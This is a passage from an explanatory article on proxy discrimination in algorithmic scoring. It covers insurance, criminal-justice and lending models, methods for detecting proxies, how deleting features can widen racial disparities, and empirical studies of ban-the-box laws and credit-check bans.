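The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC, 2007) tried to measure the two parts for the credit-based scores that car insurers use to predict claims. It obtained policies covering 2000 and 2001 from five companies with 27% of the market. Insurers had no data on their customers' race, so the FTC added it from other sources. It then compared models of insurance risk with and without controls for race, ethnicity and income. According to the FTC, the scores' effect as a proxy was 1.1% for African Americans and 0.7% for Hispanics.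 The scores were also distributed differently among racial and ethnic groups, and the agency expected this to affect the groups' average premiums.

These figures suggest that the insurance scores resembled late payment more than district, but the data came mostly from insurers that had chosen to submit them. Leibowitz (2007) noted this weakness in *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Jon Leibowitz*, though he accepted that the analysis countered the idea that scores worked mainly as a proxy. Another commissioner, Pamela Jones Harbour, dissented because she distrusted "the integrity of the underlying data set", according to the trade news site insideARM.

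The gap is harder to divide in criminal justice. *On the Direction of Discrimination* fits a race-blind model of rearrest within two years to the records of 3,175 Black and 2,103 white defendants from Broward County, using age, sex, the seriousness of the charge, the number of prior offences and the length of stay in custody. The average score is 0.543 for Black defendants and 0.438 for white defendants. Prior offences contribute to the gap, while length of stay hardly does. Black defendants had more prior offences on average, and prior offences were strongly correlated with rearrest. A feature with its own predictive value would show this pattern, but the police help to produce both the prior record and the rearrest label, so label bias could explain part of the correlation. The decomposition separates a feature's weight into two parts, but it cannot establish that the larger part is fair.

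### Many weak clues

Redundant encoding of race can also be spread over features that each reveal little. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) contrasts the name on a CV, which can reveal gender immediately, with a browsing history, which can do so only as a whole. Dwork and colleagues write that months or years of online activity may encode a person's group membership "holographically", meaning throughout the record and in no particular entry.

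Suppose that a lender has equal numbers of Black and white applicants, and that 60% of the Black applicants and 40% of the white applicants have some trait, such as an account at a particular bank. Guessing an applicant's race from this trait would be right 60% of the time. With 25 such traits, unrelated to one another within each race, guessing the race that most of them suggest would be right 85% of the time, and with 100 traits, 98% of the time. Deleting any one of the 25 traits would lower the accuracy only to 84%. Real features overlap, so accuracy would rise more slowly, but a reviewer who examines features individually may still approve all of them and leave enough information in the data to infer race.

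Features can also reveal more in combination than the sum of what each reveals alone. In Tschantz's example, the language someone speaks at home is much stronger evidence of whether they are an immigrant when the country is also known. Whether a model can use such a combination depends on its form. If race corresponds to the product of two features, a flexible model can represent that product but a linear model cannot. A lender that replaces a linear scorecard with a more flexible model may therefore increase proxy absorption without adding any data.

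A linear model can contain a proxy for a protected attribute even when no single input qualifies as one. Yeom and colleagues define a *component* of a linear model as a sum of its weighted features, each multiplied by a number from 0 to 1. A component is a proxy if both its association with the protected attribute and its influence on the score exceed set thresholds. In one illustration, the first feature is too weakly associated with the attribute and the second has too little influence on the score, but a component made of 70% of the first term and all of the second passes both thresholds. Yeom and colleagues search for such components by optimization and let the auditor exempt a feature whose use is justified. On one of two law-enforcement datasets, exempting one feature made the strongest remaining proxy significantly weaker, which suggests that this feature accounted for much of the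 proxy use.

### How to look for proxies

The algebra suggests testing for proxies by fitting the model with and without race and comparing the weights. In the two-district example, the weight on district falls from 6 points to 0 when the lender adds race, so district is purely a proxy. In the late-payment example, the weight falls only from 11 to 10. *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (2026) treats proxy discrimination as a special case of omitted-variable bias, and finds the same idea in a 2023 draft regulation from Colorado's insurance regulator, which does not use the term.

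The test is less reliable for models that spread weight over related features. Tschantz considers two features that predict the label equally well because they always have the same value. Ridge regression, a method that discourages large weights, gives each feature a weight of 0.5 when trained on both, but gives either one a weight of 1 when trained on it alone. An auditor will conclude that whichever feature they start with is a proxy for the other. Lasso, a related method that tends to set some weights to zero, may drop either one. Deciding which feature is the proxy therefore requires knowledge of the subject.

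Another approach is to set aside the lender's model and test whether race can be predicted from its inputs. *Certifying and removing disparate impact* (Feldman, Friedler and colleagues, 2014) connects this test to the "80% rule", a US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission guideline that treats a selection rate for one group below 80% of another's as a sign of disparate impact. Suppose a lender approves 20% of Black applicants. It breaks the rule if it approves more than 25% of white applicants. Someone who guessed that every approved applicant was white and every refused one was Black would then be wrong about 20% of Black applicants and less than 75% of white applicants, for an average error below 47.5%. In general, if a lender approves a share β of Black applicants and breaks the rule, someone can guess race with an average error below 1/2 − β/8.

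Conversely, if the best possible guesser has an error above this threshold, no model built on these inputs can breach the rule. In the two-district example, guessing "Black" for everyone in South and "white" for everyone in North misclassifies 20% of each group. This is far below 47.5%, so a breach is possible, and the race-blind model does breach the rule, with approval rates of 20% and 80%.

Feldman and colleagues tried the test on three datasets, covering firefighters' promotion exams, German credit applications and US incomes. No version of the data that clearly passed produced a large breach with the three types of model they used, though a few points fell slightly on the wrong side of the line. With a weak guesser, data may pass even though they contain information about race that a lender's stronger model could find. A fail shows that the information is there, but the lender's model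 might not use it. *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* makes the same point, that such tests establish the potential for proxy discrimination but do not measure its extent in a particular model.

*Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2017) breaks a model into intermediate calculations, such as one branch of a decision tree, and measures two properties of each. The first is how closely its result is tied to race, from 0 (no connection) to 1 (each reveals the other exactly). The second is its influence, meaning how often the decision would change if one applicant's result were replaced by that of another applicant chosen at random. The auditor chooses a threshold for each measure. In the two-district example, "lives in South" scores about 0.16 for its tie to race and 0.5 for influence.

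Examining a model's calculations can reveal discrimination that comparing outcomes would miss. Datta and colleagues imagine a bank that uses postcode to favour white applicants, but also offers loans to people who have shown little interest in borrowing and will probably decline. Offers no longer vary with race, yet one step in the calculation still separates white areas from Black ones. A second bank accepts applicants from one mostly white suburb and one mostly Black suburb. Its use of postcode does not separate the races, so they do not count it as proxy use.

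Datta and colleagues' tests on real data show why a person must review the proxies their method flags. A decision tree trained on the *Adult* income records without gender relied heavily on relationship status, whose values include "husband" and "wife". In a small Japanese credit dataset, also without gender, the decision tree as a whole was only weakly associated with gender, but its first question, whether the applicant was unemployed, was more strongly associated. Datta and colleagues say a lender might justify that question as a business necessity, and they leave such decisions to a human judge. Their method requires access to the model's internals and can miss many weak proxies that act together. It also does not show that a feature influences the model because of its association with race, since the influence and the association can have unrelated causes.

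Sharma (2026), in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, proposed a test for features that reveal race for only a few people. Suppose a rare answer on an application form comes almost entirely from one group. The feature's overall correlation with race will be tiny because most applicants give other answers, but a flexible model can single out the people who give that one. The test divides a feature's values into regions and examines the one where the group's share is largest. In simulations with one such concentration, the group's share in the region the test selected reached 91%, while the feature's correlation with group membership stayed at 0.02.

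The threshold for this share depends on the group's size. If the group makes up a share π of all applicants, the test flags the feature when its share in some region reaches

T = Bπ / (1 − π + Bπ)

B is a *Bayes factor*, the number of times more common a region must be among members of the group than among everyone else for the test to flag it. A fixed threshold on the group's share of the region would treat groups unequally. A 95% threshold would require the region to be about 614 times more common among members of a group that is 3% of applicants, but only 4.75 times more common for a group that is 80% of applicants. In the two-district example, 80% of Black and 20% of white applicants live in South, a factor of 4. Sharma uses B = 19 and B = 3 as illustrations. At B = 19 the threshold is 95% and district passes, although it is purely a proxy. At B = 3 the threshold is 75% and the test flags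 it.

Sharma leaves the choice of B to the lender, and suggests using features that reviewers already accept, such as credit scores, as a guide. A lender that sets B this way will pass any new feature that reveals no more about race than its existing ones. Sharma acknowledges that the test also covers only single features. Each of the 25 weak traits described above has a factor of 1.5 and would pass at either setting, although together they reveal race 85% of the time. Where lenders have to estimate race from names and addresses, the test does not work for postcode, because the estimate is already based partly on it. Sharma works for Upstart, an online lending marketplace that funded the research and has patents pending on the methods, which include a way of adjusting flagged features.

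### Why "proxy" has no agreed definition

These tests disagree partly because they measure different things. Tschantz surveyed the definitions in earlier work and broke them into elements. These include whether a feature can predict race, whether the model uses it, whether race is absent from the model, whether decisions differ by race, and whether using the feature causes that difference. Two more elements concern motive or mechanism, namely whether the model uses the feature because it predicts race and whether it does so because race is unavailable. In the two-district example, district has all these elements.

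In most cases, it is less clear whether a feature is a proxy. Tschantz considers a model that predicts sickle cell anaemia from a genetic test for the allele that causes it. The allele is more common in some races than others, so the test result partly predicts race, and the model uses it. Yet it seems odd to call the result a proxy for race, since the allele is far more closely connected with the disease than race is. Counting a feature as a proxy only when it matches the attribute perfectly does not solve the problem. In a gym with sex-segregated locker rooms, the locker room someone uses reveals their sex exactly, but a model could use it to predict which exit they will take without the prediction having anything to do with sex.

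A feature's capacity to act as a proxy for race depends on the population. Tschantz imagines a feature that is uncorrelated with race worldwide, strongly correlated with it in the United States, uncorrelated in Georgia and strongly correlated in Atlanta. A company offers a hiring model that uses this feature to customers worldwide, but most of them are in Atlanta. No statistical rule determines which of these populations an auditor should use.

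Under *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions* (2025), a feature that adds nothing to a model's accuracy has no proxy power, however closely it correlates with the protected attribute. *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions* (2025) defines a proxy relative to the auditor's background knowledge, and proves that there is no proxy if that knowledge includes nothing about the protected attribute. That result is hard to reconcile with the view of Dwork and colleagues that a redundant encoding can do harm even if nobody recognizes it.

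Defining a proxy only by its capacity to predict race would rule out many of the features that make a model accurate. The legal scholars Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst, quoted in *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025), observe that criteria relevant to a sound decision can "also happen to serve as reliable proxies for class membership".

Tschantz doubts that "proxy discrimination" can be given a single precise definition, because a narrow one would leave out much of what worries people and a broad one would forbid almost all classification. He prefers to use the term for a cluster of related concerns. It fits a case better when more of these elements are present and when each is stronger.

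## Why can deleting more features make disparities worse?

A lender that has deleted race and still sees a racial gap may delete other features that correlate with race. This risks making its scores so coarse that neighbours all receive the same average. Coarse scores do the most harm to safe borrowers who live among risky ones, and in a segregated city many of those safe borrowers may belong to the same race.

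### The two districts with debt

Suppose again that a lender has 100 applicants in South, 80 of them Black, and 100 in North, 80 of them white. This time only debt affects the risk of default. Applicants with low debt default 5% of the time and those with high debt 25%. Half of the applicants in South and three quarters in North have low debt, and within each district the proportion is the same for both races. A repaid loan earns the lender $120 and a default costs it $880, so it expects to profit from lending to anyone whose risk is below 12%.

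| Applicants | Black | White | Score with debt | Score with district alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South, low debt | 40 | 10 | 5% | 15% |
| South, high debt | 40 | 10 | 25% | 15% |
| North, low debt | 15 | 60 | 5% | 10% |
| North, high debt | 5 | 20 | 25% | 10% |

With debt in the model, the lender approves everyone with low debt, who make up 55% of Black applicants and 70% of white ones. It makes 125 loans, expects about 6 defaults and earns $8,750. If it deletes debt and keeps district, it approves everyone in North and no one in South. It then approves 20% of Black applicants and 80% of white ones, so the gap in approval rates grows from 15 percentage points to 60. The lender now makes 100 loans, expects 10 defaults and earns $2,000. Fifty applicants in South with low debt lose their loans, 40 of them Black. Twenty-five applicants in North with high debt gain loans, 20 of them white.

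The lender might have deleted debt to make the model fairer. In this example, 45% of Black applicants and 30% of white applicants have high debt, so a strict search for features correlated with race would flag it. District is a much stronger proxy for race, but if the lender deleted that too, all 200 applicants would score 12.5% and the lender would refuse them all.

The formula for omitted-variable bias also explains the weight on district, with debt as the omitted variable instead of race. High debt raises the risk of default by 20 percentage points, and it is 25 percentage points more common among applicants in South than in North. Deleting debt therefore raises the weight on district from zero to 20 × 0.25 = 5 points. Adding race to the model would not change this weight, because Black and white applicants in the same district default equally often. An auditor who looked for proxies by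 fitting the model with and without race would therefore find nothing wrong.

Average scores would not reveal the problem either, because they are 14% for Black applicants and 11% for white applicants under both models. The effect of the deletion on approvals depends on the lender's cut-off:

| Cut-off | Approved with debt (Black, white) | Approved with district alone (Black, white) |
|---|---|---|
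| 8% | 55%, 70% | 0%, 0% |
| 12% | 55%, 70% | 20%, 80% |
| 16% | 55%, 70% | 100%, 100% |

Only the 12% cut-off falls between the two districts' averages. At 16% the lender approves everyone, so the gap disappears, but it can expect 25 defaults on 200 loans. At 8% the gap disappears because nobody gets a loan. Coarsening can therefore widen or close a disparity, and closing it may not be an improvement.

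Corbett-Davies and Goel give an example of the latter from Broward County, using a rule that detains defendants whose estimated risk of violent reoffending is above 25%. Among defendants who would not reoffend, the rule detains a larger share of Black defendants than white ones. They reduced the share for Black defendants by pooling low-risk and high-risk Black defendants and giving each pool its average score. The error rates became equal only when the scores for Black defendants were barely better than random. The chance that someone who reoffends has a higher score than someone who does not, a standard measure of accuracy, fell from 76% to 57%, where 50% is guessing. Which Black defendants the rule detained then depended largely on chance.

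### Why calibration does not detect redlining

The scores based on district alone are calibrated by race. Among applicants who score 15%, Black and white applicants both default 15% of the time, and among those who score 10%, both default 10% of the time. The scores that came from deleting race in the earlier example were not calibrated by race, although they produced the same approval rates of 20% and 80%. A regulator who checked only calibration would accept the model that ignores debt.

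*Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues, 2017) shows that someone could exploit this weakness deliberately. In its example, an official wants to release every white defendant before trial, including the dangerous ones, without appearing to discriminate. He detains anyone, of either race, whose estimated risk of reoffending is at least 30%. In both groups, 20% of defendants reoffend. For Black defendants, his algorithm uses prior arrests and other information to distinguish risks of 10%, 20% and 40%. For white defendants, it ignores this information and gives everyone a score of 20%. The scores are calibrated, but the official detains no white defendants because they all score below 30%.

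Suppose that 40 of every 100 Black defendants are low risk, 40 average and 20 high, which gives the overall reoffending rate of 20%. The official detains the 20 at high risk. If the mix of risks is the same among white defendants, he releases 20 of them in every 100 who are equally dangerous, and 8 of those 20 will reoffend. If he had applied the same threshold honestly, he would have treated the two races identically.

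Instead of giving everyone the same score, the official can add random noise to accurate scores for the favoured group and then refit a model to the outcomes, a general method that Corbett-Davies and colleagues describe. The refitted scores are calibrated but bunch around the group's average, because noisy scores predict outcomes less accurately. If that average is below the threshold, few or no members of the group will exceed it. Someone who sees only the scores and the outcomes cannot tell whether the data on the group were poor to begin with or whether someone degraded them.

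The official in the courtroom example ignores information about the group he favours because the average white defendant is on the right side of the threshold. A redlining lender ignores information about the group it disfavours because the average applicant from a redlined neighbourhood is on the wrong side.

Corbett-Davies and Goel warn that broad risk categories can also hide different standards for different groups, even when the categories are calibrated. Courts often receive only a label such as "high risk", without a probability. Suppose the "high risk" category contains, for one group, equal numbers of people with risks of 20% and 40%, and for another group only people with a risk of 30%. The label is calibrated, since 30% of the people in the category reoffend in each group. Yet a member of the first group with a 20% risk gets the label, and a member of the second with a 25% risk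 does not. Using the same standard for both groups will typically produce categories that are not calibrated.

Corbett-Davies and colleagues knew of no evidence that any organization had deliberately left out information to produce such effects. However, their own model, fit to the Broward County records without race, predicted violent reoffending slightly better than COMPAS, the commercial score used there (75% against 73% on the accuracy measure above). COMPAS was therefore not making full use of the available information, although a two-point difference is weak evidence of whether this hurt either race.

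Corbett-Davies and colleagues also note that developers often try to be fair by dropping a feature that predicts the outcome less well for one race than for another. Housing stability, for example, might be a weaker sign of reoffending among minority defendants than among white ones. But dropping it can make the scores coarser. The researchers propose inspecting the algorithm as well as its decisions. In the example of the two districts, an auditor would have to obtain data on the applicants' debts, which the lender's model does not use, and discover that half of the refused applicants in South had a default risk of 5%.

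### Two theorems about simple scores

Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2018) study coarsening in general terms in *Simplicity Creates Inequity*. In their model, a decision-maker ranks applicants and admits a fixed share from the top. An applicant's true quality is a function f of their features. Applicants belong to an advantaged group A or a disadvantaged group D, and membership has no effect on f once all the features are known. *Efficiency* is the average quality of the people admitted, and *equity* is the share of them in D.

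A *simple* score groups applicants into cells. Applicants in the same cell share the values of some features but can differ on the others, and they all get the same score, which is the cell's average quality. At least one cell must include people of different quality, since otherwise nothing has been simplified. Deleting a feature produces cells of this kind, and so does a short decision tree.

The theorems depend on a *disadvantage condition*. Write μ(x, A) for the fraction of all applicants who belong to A and have features x. If f(x) is greater than f(x′), then

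μ(x, A) / μ(x, D) > μ(x′, A) / μ(x′, D)

Kleinberg and Mullainathan assume that group A's share of the people with a given set of features rises as the features get better. They also assume that no averages happen to be exactly equal, which tiny random changes to the numbers would ensure.

Their main theorem is that every simple score can be *strictly improved*. This means that some other score is at least as good on both efficiency and equity at every admission rate, and better on both at one or more rates.

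An example using only debt illustrates the proof. Of the lender's 200 applicants, 55 Black and 70 white applicants have low debt, and 45 Black and 30 white applicants have high debt. This satisfies the disadvantage condition, with Black applicants as D. If the lender has no information about the applicants, all 200 are in one cell with a risk of 12.5%. Lending to 100 of them at random produces, on average, 50 loans to Black applicants and 12.5 defaults. Suppose the lender instead puts the 55 Black applicants with low debt in their own cell and ranks it first. The other 145 applicants have an average risk of about 15.3%. The lender approves all 55 applicants in the new cell and picks 45 of the others at random, and about 14 of those 45 will be Black. On average, it now makes about 69 loans to Black applicants and has 9.7 defaults, so it lends to more Black applicants and has fewer defaults.

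The general proof shows that a similar change can improve every simple score. The change takes strong members of D out of a cell whose average lowers their scores, or weak members of A out of a cell whose average raises theirs. Sometimes the only improvement is to move some people and leave others with identical features behind, so chance decides which of them benefit.

The theorem has a serious limitation for race-blind models, because its improved rule ranks low-debt Black applicants ahead of white applicants with the same debt, which in lending would be disparate treatment. A race-blind lender that learned everyone's debt would rank all 125 low-debt applicants first. It would expect only 5 defaults on 100 loans, but about 44 of the loans would go to Black applicants, down from 50. Kleinberg and Mullainathan allow their improved scores to use group membership partly because some groups,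 such as people from disadvantaged areas, are not legally protected. They add that one cannot judge what is lost through a prohibition without first considering what would happen without it.

Contrary to a common misreading of the paper, deleting a feature can raise equity, as the paper's own example shows. Suppose that applicants come equally from groups A and D, and that only those with both of two qualifications are good candidates. In A, 90% have the first qualification and 80% the second. In D, the figures are 10% and 20%. The two qualifications are independent within each group. A college that checks both and admits everyone who has both takes 37% of applicants, of whom 2.7% come from D. If it checks only the first qualification and admits the same number, 10% come from D, but only 74% of the students admitted have both qualifications. This is consistent with the theorem, under which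 a third rule would beat the one-qualification rule on both equity and the share of admitted students with both qualifications. In this case, the college can find one by first admitting the members of D who have both.

Kleinberg and Mullainathan also prove that if a score merges people of different quality and ignores which group they belong to, adding group membership always raises efficiency and lowers equity. In the lender's case, everyone scores 12.5% when debt is unknown. If the lender then learns race, Black applicants score 14% and white applicants 11%. A lender making 100 loans would make them all to white applicants and expect 11 defaults. If the lender knew everyone's debt, learning race would not change its predictions. Kleinberg and Mullainathan give the example of a college that stops reading admissions essays. If students from poorly funded schools write fewer strong essays,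 the college then has a reason to mark down applicants from those schools, including those who wrote excellent essays.

The incentive can be strong enough for group membership to replace a real qualification. Suppose that an applicant needs at least two of three qualifications, and that 90% of A and 10% of D have each one, independently of the others. If an employer can check only one thing about each applicant and wants to hire half of them, 91% of its hires will be suitable if it checks a qualification and 97% if it checks group membership. This requires an extreme difference between the groups. If the figures were 60% and 40%, 76% of hires would be suitable if the employer checked a qualification and 65% if it checked membership.

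Unlike a human decision-maker who sees a name or a face, a race-blind model cannot respond to this incentive by using race. Its other weights can still shift, though, as the weight on district did when the lender deleted debt.

Both theorems depend heavily on the disadvantage condition, and a lower average in D is not enough to satisfy it. In one of Kleinberg and Mullainathan's examples, the average quality is 0.182 in A and 0.174 in D, but members of D are better on average both among applicants who have a certain feature (0.825 against 0.72) and among those who lack it (0.05 against 0.047). This is a case of *Simpson's paradox*, in which a comparison between two groups reverses when each is divided into the same subgroups. Here, adding group membership to a score that uses only this feature makes it both more efficient and more equitable.

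The theorems do not cover the lender that knows both debt and district either, because low-debt applicants in South are safer than high-debt applicants in North, but a larger share of them are Black. In that example race also adds nothing to a score based on district, so the lender has no incentive to use it. The gap widens from 15 points to 60 because of coarsening by a segregated feature, an effect that does not depend on the theorems. The theorems also do not cover linear models, which many lenders use. A linear score does not sort people into cells, and its value need not equal the average outcome of those who receive it. Kleinberg and Mullainathan leave open whether similar results hold for these models.

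### What employers did when they lost information

Hiring laws have provided natural tests of what happens when decision-makers lose a feature. "Ban the box" laws, named after the tick-box on application forms, stop employers from asking about criminal records until late in hiring. Their supporters want to help people with records find work and to reduce racial disparities, since Black men are more likely to have records. But employers may guess who has a record from what they can still see, including race.

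Agan and Starr (2018), in *Ban the Box, Criminal Records, and Racial Discrimination*, sent about 15,000 online applications from fictitious young men to employers in New Jersey and New York City before and after ban-the-box laws took effect. They varied whether the applicant had a distinctively Black or white name and whether he had a felony conviction. Among employers that asked about criminal records, applicants without a conviction were 63% more likely to get a callback. At companies that had to remove the question about records, white applicants received 7% more callbacks than similar Black applicants before the laws and 43% more afterwards.

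The losses fell mainly on Black men without convictions. Econofact's *The Effects of 'Ban the Box' on the Employment of Black Men* reports that callbacks fell more for them than they rose for Black men with records. White men with records gained most, because employers seemed to assume that no white applicant had one. Agan and Starr think employers were relying on exaggerated ideas of how much conviction rates differ by race. If so, the employers acted worse than Kleinberg and Mullainathan's decision-maker, who at least uses correct averages.

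Because Agan and Starr wrote the applications, differences in education or experience cannot explain the result. But the applicants were fictitious, so the study could measure only callbacks, not hiring. Doleac and Hansen (2018), in *The unintended consequences of "ban the box"*, measured employment. They used the Current Population Survey, a US government household survey, from 2004 to 2014, and compared places that adopted the laws at different times. Their main group was men aged 25 to 34 without a college degree. The laws reduced the probability of employment by 3.4 percentage points (5.1%) for Black men in this group and by 2.3 points (2.9%) for Hispanic men, though the Hispanic estimate was only marginally significant.

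Doleac and Hansen found several patterns consistent with employers using race to guess who had a criminal record. The effect on Black men was smaller where Black people made up more of the population, and it was not significant in the South, perhaps because employers there could not easily reject so many applicants. It was larger when national unemployment was high and employers could be choosier. Older Black men without degrees, who are less likely to have been in prison recently, became more likely to have jobs.

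Later work has weakened the employment result. Burton and Wasser (2025), in *Revisiting the Unintended Consequences of Ban the Box*, corrected errors in how Doleac and Hansen had recorded the laws. The estimates from the Current Population Survey hardly changed. But Burton and Wasser found no detectable effect on employment in the American Community Survey, which is much larger and should make an effect of that size easier to detect. They could not explain the disagreement by the make-up of the samples or the survey weights. Doleac and Hansen had distrusted the American Community Survey because its employment questions changed in 2008, though they had found a negative effect in it when they used only the later years.

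By contrast, Doleac and Hansen report that a study by Daniel Shoag and Stan Veuger found employment rose in high-crime neighbourhoods, where more residents have records, relative to low-crime ones. Doleac and Hansen object that the makeup of those neighbourhoods may have changed over the period. Both findings could be true, since a law might help people with records and hurt young Black men without them. The experiment is strong evidence that employers treated Black applicants worse at the first stage of hiring, but the net effect on jobs remains in dispute.

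Even if the harm is real, people disagree about what caused it. The law professor Noah Zatz argues that ban-the-box laws should not be blamed for an effect of employers' racial stereotyping. In *Ban the Box and Perverse Consequences, Part III*, he adds that critics overlook how racial harms accumulate. On this view, the right response is to keep the ban and enforce the law against racial discrimination. That remedy suits human employers, who can see race, but it would be harder to apply to a lender's model that has never received race and has only moved weight from debt to district.

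Credit reports are a closer parallel to lending data. Several US states have banned most employers from using them to screen job applicants, partly because Black applicants have worse credit on average. Bartik and Nelson (2025), in *Deleting a Signal*, found that the bans reduced the job-finding rate of Black job-seekers by 3 percentage points. Black workers hired under the bans were also 4 percentage points more likely to lose their jobs involuntarily, which suggests that employers were choosing less well among Black applicants. According to the abstract of an earlier version, which appears in Public Citizen's *The racial effects of pre-employment credit screening*, the economists compared workers who were covered with workers who were not, using the fact that the bans arrived at different times in different places and exempted some jobs.

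Removing information that counts against a group can still harm it. Bartik and Nelson argue that the effect depends on how precise that information was compared with what remains, and not necessarily on the group's average. They estimate that errors in other screening tools, such as interviews, have a standard deviation about 60% larger for Black job-seekers than for white ones.

Suppose that Black and white applicants have the same average ability, and measure ability in units of its standard deviation. A signal whose errors have standard deviation s has a precision of 1/s². If an applicant comes out one unit above average on every signal, the employer's best estimate of his ability is

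P / (1 + P)

where P is the sum of the signals' precisions. Let s be 1 for a white applicant's interview, 1.6 for a Black applicant's interview and 1 for either applicant's credit report. With both signals, the estimates are 0.67 for the white applicant and 0.58 for the Black applicant. Without the credit report they fall to 0.50 and 0.28. An employer that hires anyone above 0.4 would have hired both men before the ban and hires only the white one after it. The groups' average credit plays no part in this calculation. The Black applicant loses more because the employer has less reliable information to fall back on, and so its estimate moves further towards the average.

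Doleac and Hansen cite two studies of other hiring tests. Abigail Wozniak found that Black employment rose by 7% to 30% when employers required drug tests, apparently because Black men who did not use drugs could prove it. David Autor and David Scarborough studied a national company that introduced personality tests, on which minority applicants tend to score lower. The company hired more productive workers, and the racial composition of its staff did not change. A new test helps a group if its members do better on it than employers had assumed, so adding information will not always narrow a gap.

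Credit-check bans can help some of the people they were meant to protect and disadvantage others. *"No More Credit Score"*, a study published by the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, found that employment rose among residents of the census tracts with the lowest credit scores, with the largest gains in better-paid jobs and in government. But employers began to ask for more education and experience. The study concludes that these changes left Black workers, people under 22 and people with middling-to-low credit scores relatively worse off.

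## What happened when race was left out of real models?

Employers who lost access to criminal records or credit reports could still see an applicant's name or face. A model uses only the data it is given, so researchers can measure the effect of removing race more directly. They fit a model to the same records twice, once with race and once without, and compare the scores. When a company keeps its model secret, outsiders can sometimes compare two versions of the product.

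### Mortgages and personal loans

Many lenders have replaced simple scorecards with machine-learning models, which can find curved relationships and combinations of features that a linear model misses. *Predictably Unequal* (Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues, 2022) compared the two kinds of model at predicting default on US mortgages. Black and Hispanic borrowers were less likely than other borrowers to gain from the switch to machine learning. In a simulated credit market, the machine-learning model also widened differences in interest rates both between and within racial groups.

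Two mechanisms could explain this. The more powerful model might reconstruct race from the other features, a form of proxy absorption that Fuster and colleagues call triangulation. Or it might fit the relationship between the permitted features and default more accurately, which they call flexibility. They attributed the changes mainly to flexibility.

An invented example shows how a more flexible model can widen the racial gap in scores through its flexibility alone. Suppose that 300 past borrowers are split equally among those with zero, one and two late payments, and that these groups default at rates of 4%, 5% and 15%, whatever the borrowers' race. A linear model has to add the same amount of risk for each late payment, so it predicts rates of 2.5%, 8% and 13.5%. A flexible model predicts the true rates. Two late payments appear on the records of 60 of the 100 Black borrowers and 40 of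 the 200 white borrowers, and the rest of each group is split evenly between zero and one. The average predicted rate is 10.2% for Black borrowers and 6.9% for white borrowers under the linear model, and 10.8% and 6.6% under the flexible one. The gap grows from 3.3 points to 4.2, although race adds nothing to the prediction once the lender knows about late payments. Searching the flexible model for proxies for race would not help, because it isn't using any.

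The interest-rate result is a prediction about how competing lenders would behave, and Fuster and colleagues had to build their own models. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (Coots, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) uses data from a large US online platform that approves and prices personal loans without human involvement. The main dataset covers 79,251 three-year loans from 2019, including monthly repayments and every feature the platform's model uses. The model receives neither race nor gender. For the audit, the platform estimated race from surnames and addresses, and gender from first names.

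The researchers compared the profit earned on loans to each group. Default rates would have been a poor test because two groups that face the same cut-off can have different average risks below it. But a lender that prices risk accurately should earn similar returns from every group. If one group's loans earn more, the lender has probably charged its members too much for their risk. Loans to white, Hispanic and Asian borrowers returned between 8.3% and 8.8% a year, while loans to Black borrowers returned 7.7%. Loans to women returned 9.1% and loans to men 8.3%. On this measure, the platform undercharged Black borrowers and men.

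Coots and colleagues considered other explanations. The platform might have accepted lower returns on safer loans, but Black and male borrowers were among the riskiest groups, and the platform's target returns for them were among the highest. Those borrowers might also have been better at shopping around, but the pattern persisted when the researchers estimated what the platform would have earned if every approved applicant had taken the first offer.

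They concluded that the risk estimates were partly to blame. The platform withheld its score, so they trained a race- and gender-blind model on the same features. It was well calibrated for white, Hispanic and Asian borrowers, but it underestimated default among Black borrowers and slightly overestimated it among women. The platform's own model seemed to have the same fault, because at any given interest rate, Black borrowers defaulted more often than white borrowers, and women less often than men. The error for Black borrowers resembles the one in the first two-district example, in which deleting race made scores too low for Black applicants and too high for white ones.

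Adding race and gender to the researchers' model corrected the errors. It would also have reduced approvals by 3 percentage points for Black applicants and raised them by 1 point for other racial groups. Average interest rates for Black borrowers would have risen by 0.8 points, which adds about $4 a month to a three-year, $10,000 loan at 15%. Coots and colleagues offer these figures only as an illustration, because a lender that used such a model would break the law.

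The audit covers one lender, and a test based on profits cannot detect discrimination in approvals. If the platform had refused some Black applicants at random and priced loans to the others correctly, returns would have been the same for every group. The estimates of race also depend partly on addresses, so some of what the researchers attribute to race may reflect neighbourhood. The researchers could not say why Black borrowers were riskier than the features implied, though unequal access to informal financial support is one possibility. They cite other recent work that found errors in the same direction, with consumer credit scores underestimating the risk of Black borrowers and scores for subprime borrowers overestimating the risk of women.

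Many Black applicants fare worse than white ones before anyone adjusts for risk. *Decomposing Discrimination* (2026) examines applications for conventional home-purchase mortgages in New York State in 2022:

| | White applicants | Black applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 82,721 | 6,744 |
| Denied | 9.5% | 17.0% |
| Average income | $204,500 | $143,600 |
| Debt payments as a share of income | 36.2% | 39.1% |
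| Loan as a share of the home's value | 79.0% | 86.7% |
| Minority share of the neighbourhood's population | 27.2% | 57.7% |

On a $400,000 home, the loan-to-value figures imply a down payment of $84,000 for the average white applicant and $53,200 for the average Black applicant. A race-blind model that used these features would probably still reject Black applicants more often. The raw gap in denials does not separate the effects of risk, past discrimination in wealth and housing, and lenders' treatment of similar applicants. It is also compatible with the audit of personal loans, since a group can be refused more often and still pay slightly less than its recorded default rate would imply.

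In *Hidden in the Reasons*, Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026) gave language models 8,373 pairs of mortgage applications that differed only in whether the address was in a mostly minority or mostly white area. They found that disparities could appear in the reasons given for denial.

### Facebook's advertising tools

Facebook's Lookalike Audiences tool takes a list of people from an advertiser, such as its customers, and finds other users who resemble them. In 2018, the National Fair Housing Alliance and others sued Facebook over housing discrimination. Under a March 2019 settlement, Facebook created a version for housing, credit and job advertisements called Special Ad Audiences, which ignored age, gender, relationship status, religious and political views, school, zip code and the "interested in" field. The ignored fields did not include race, but they did include zip code, a common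 proxy for it.

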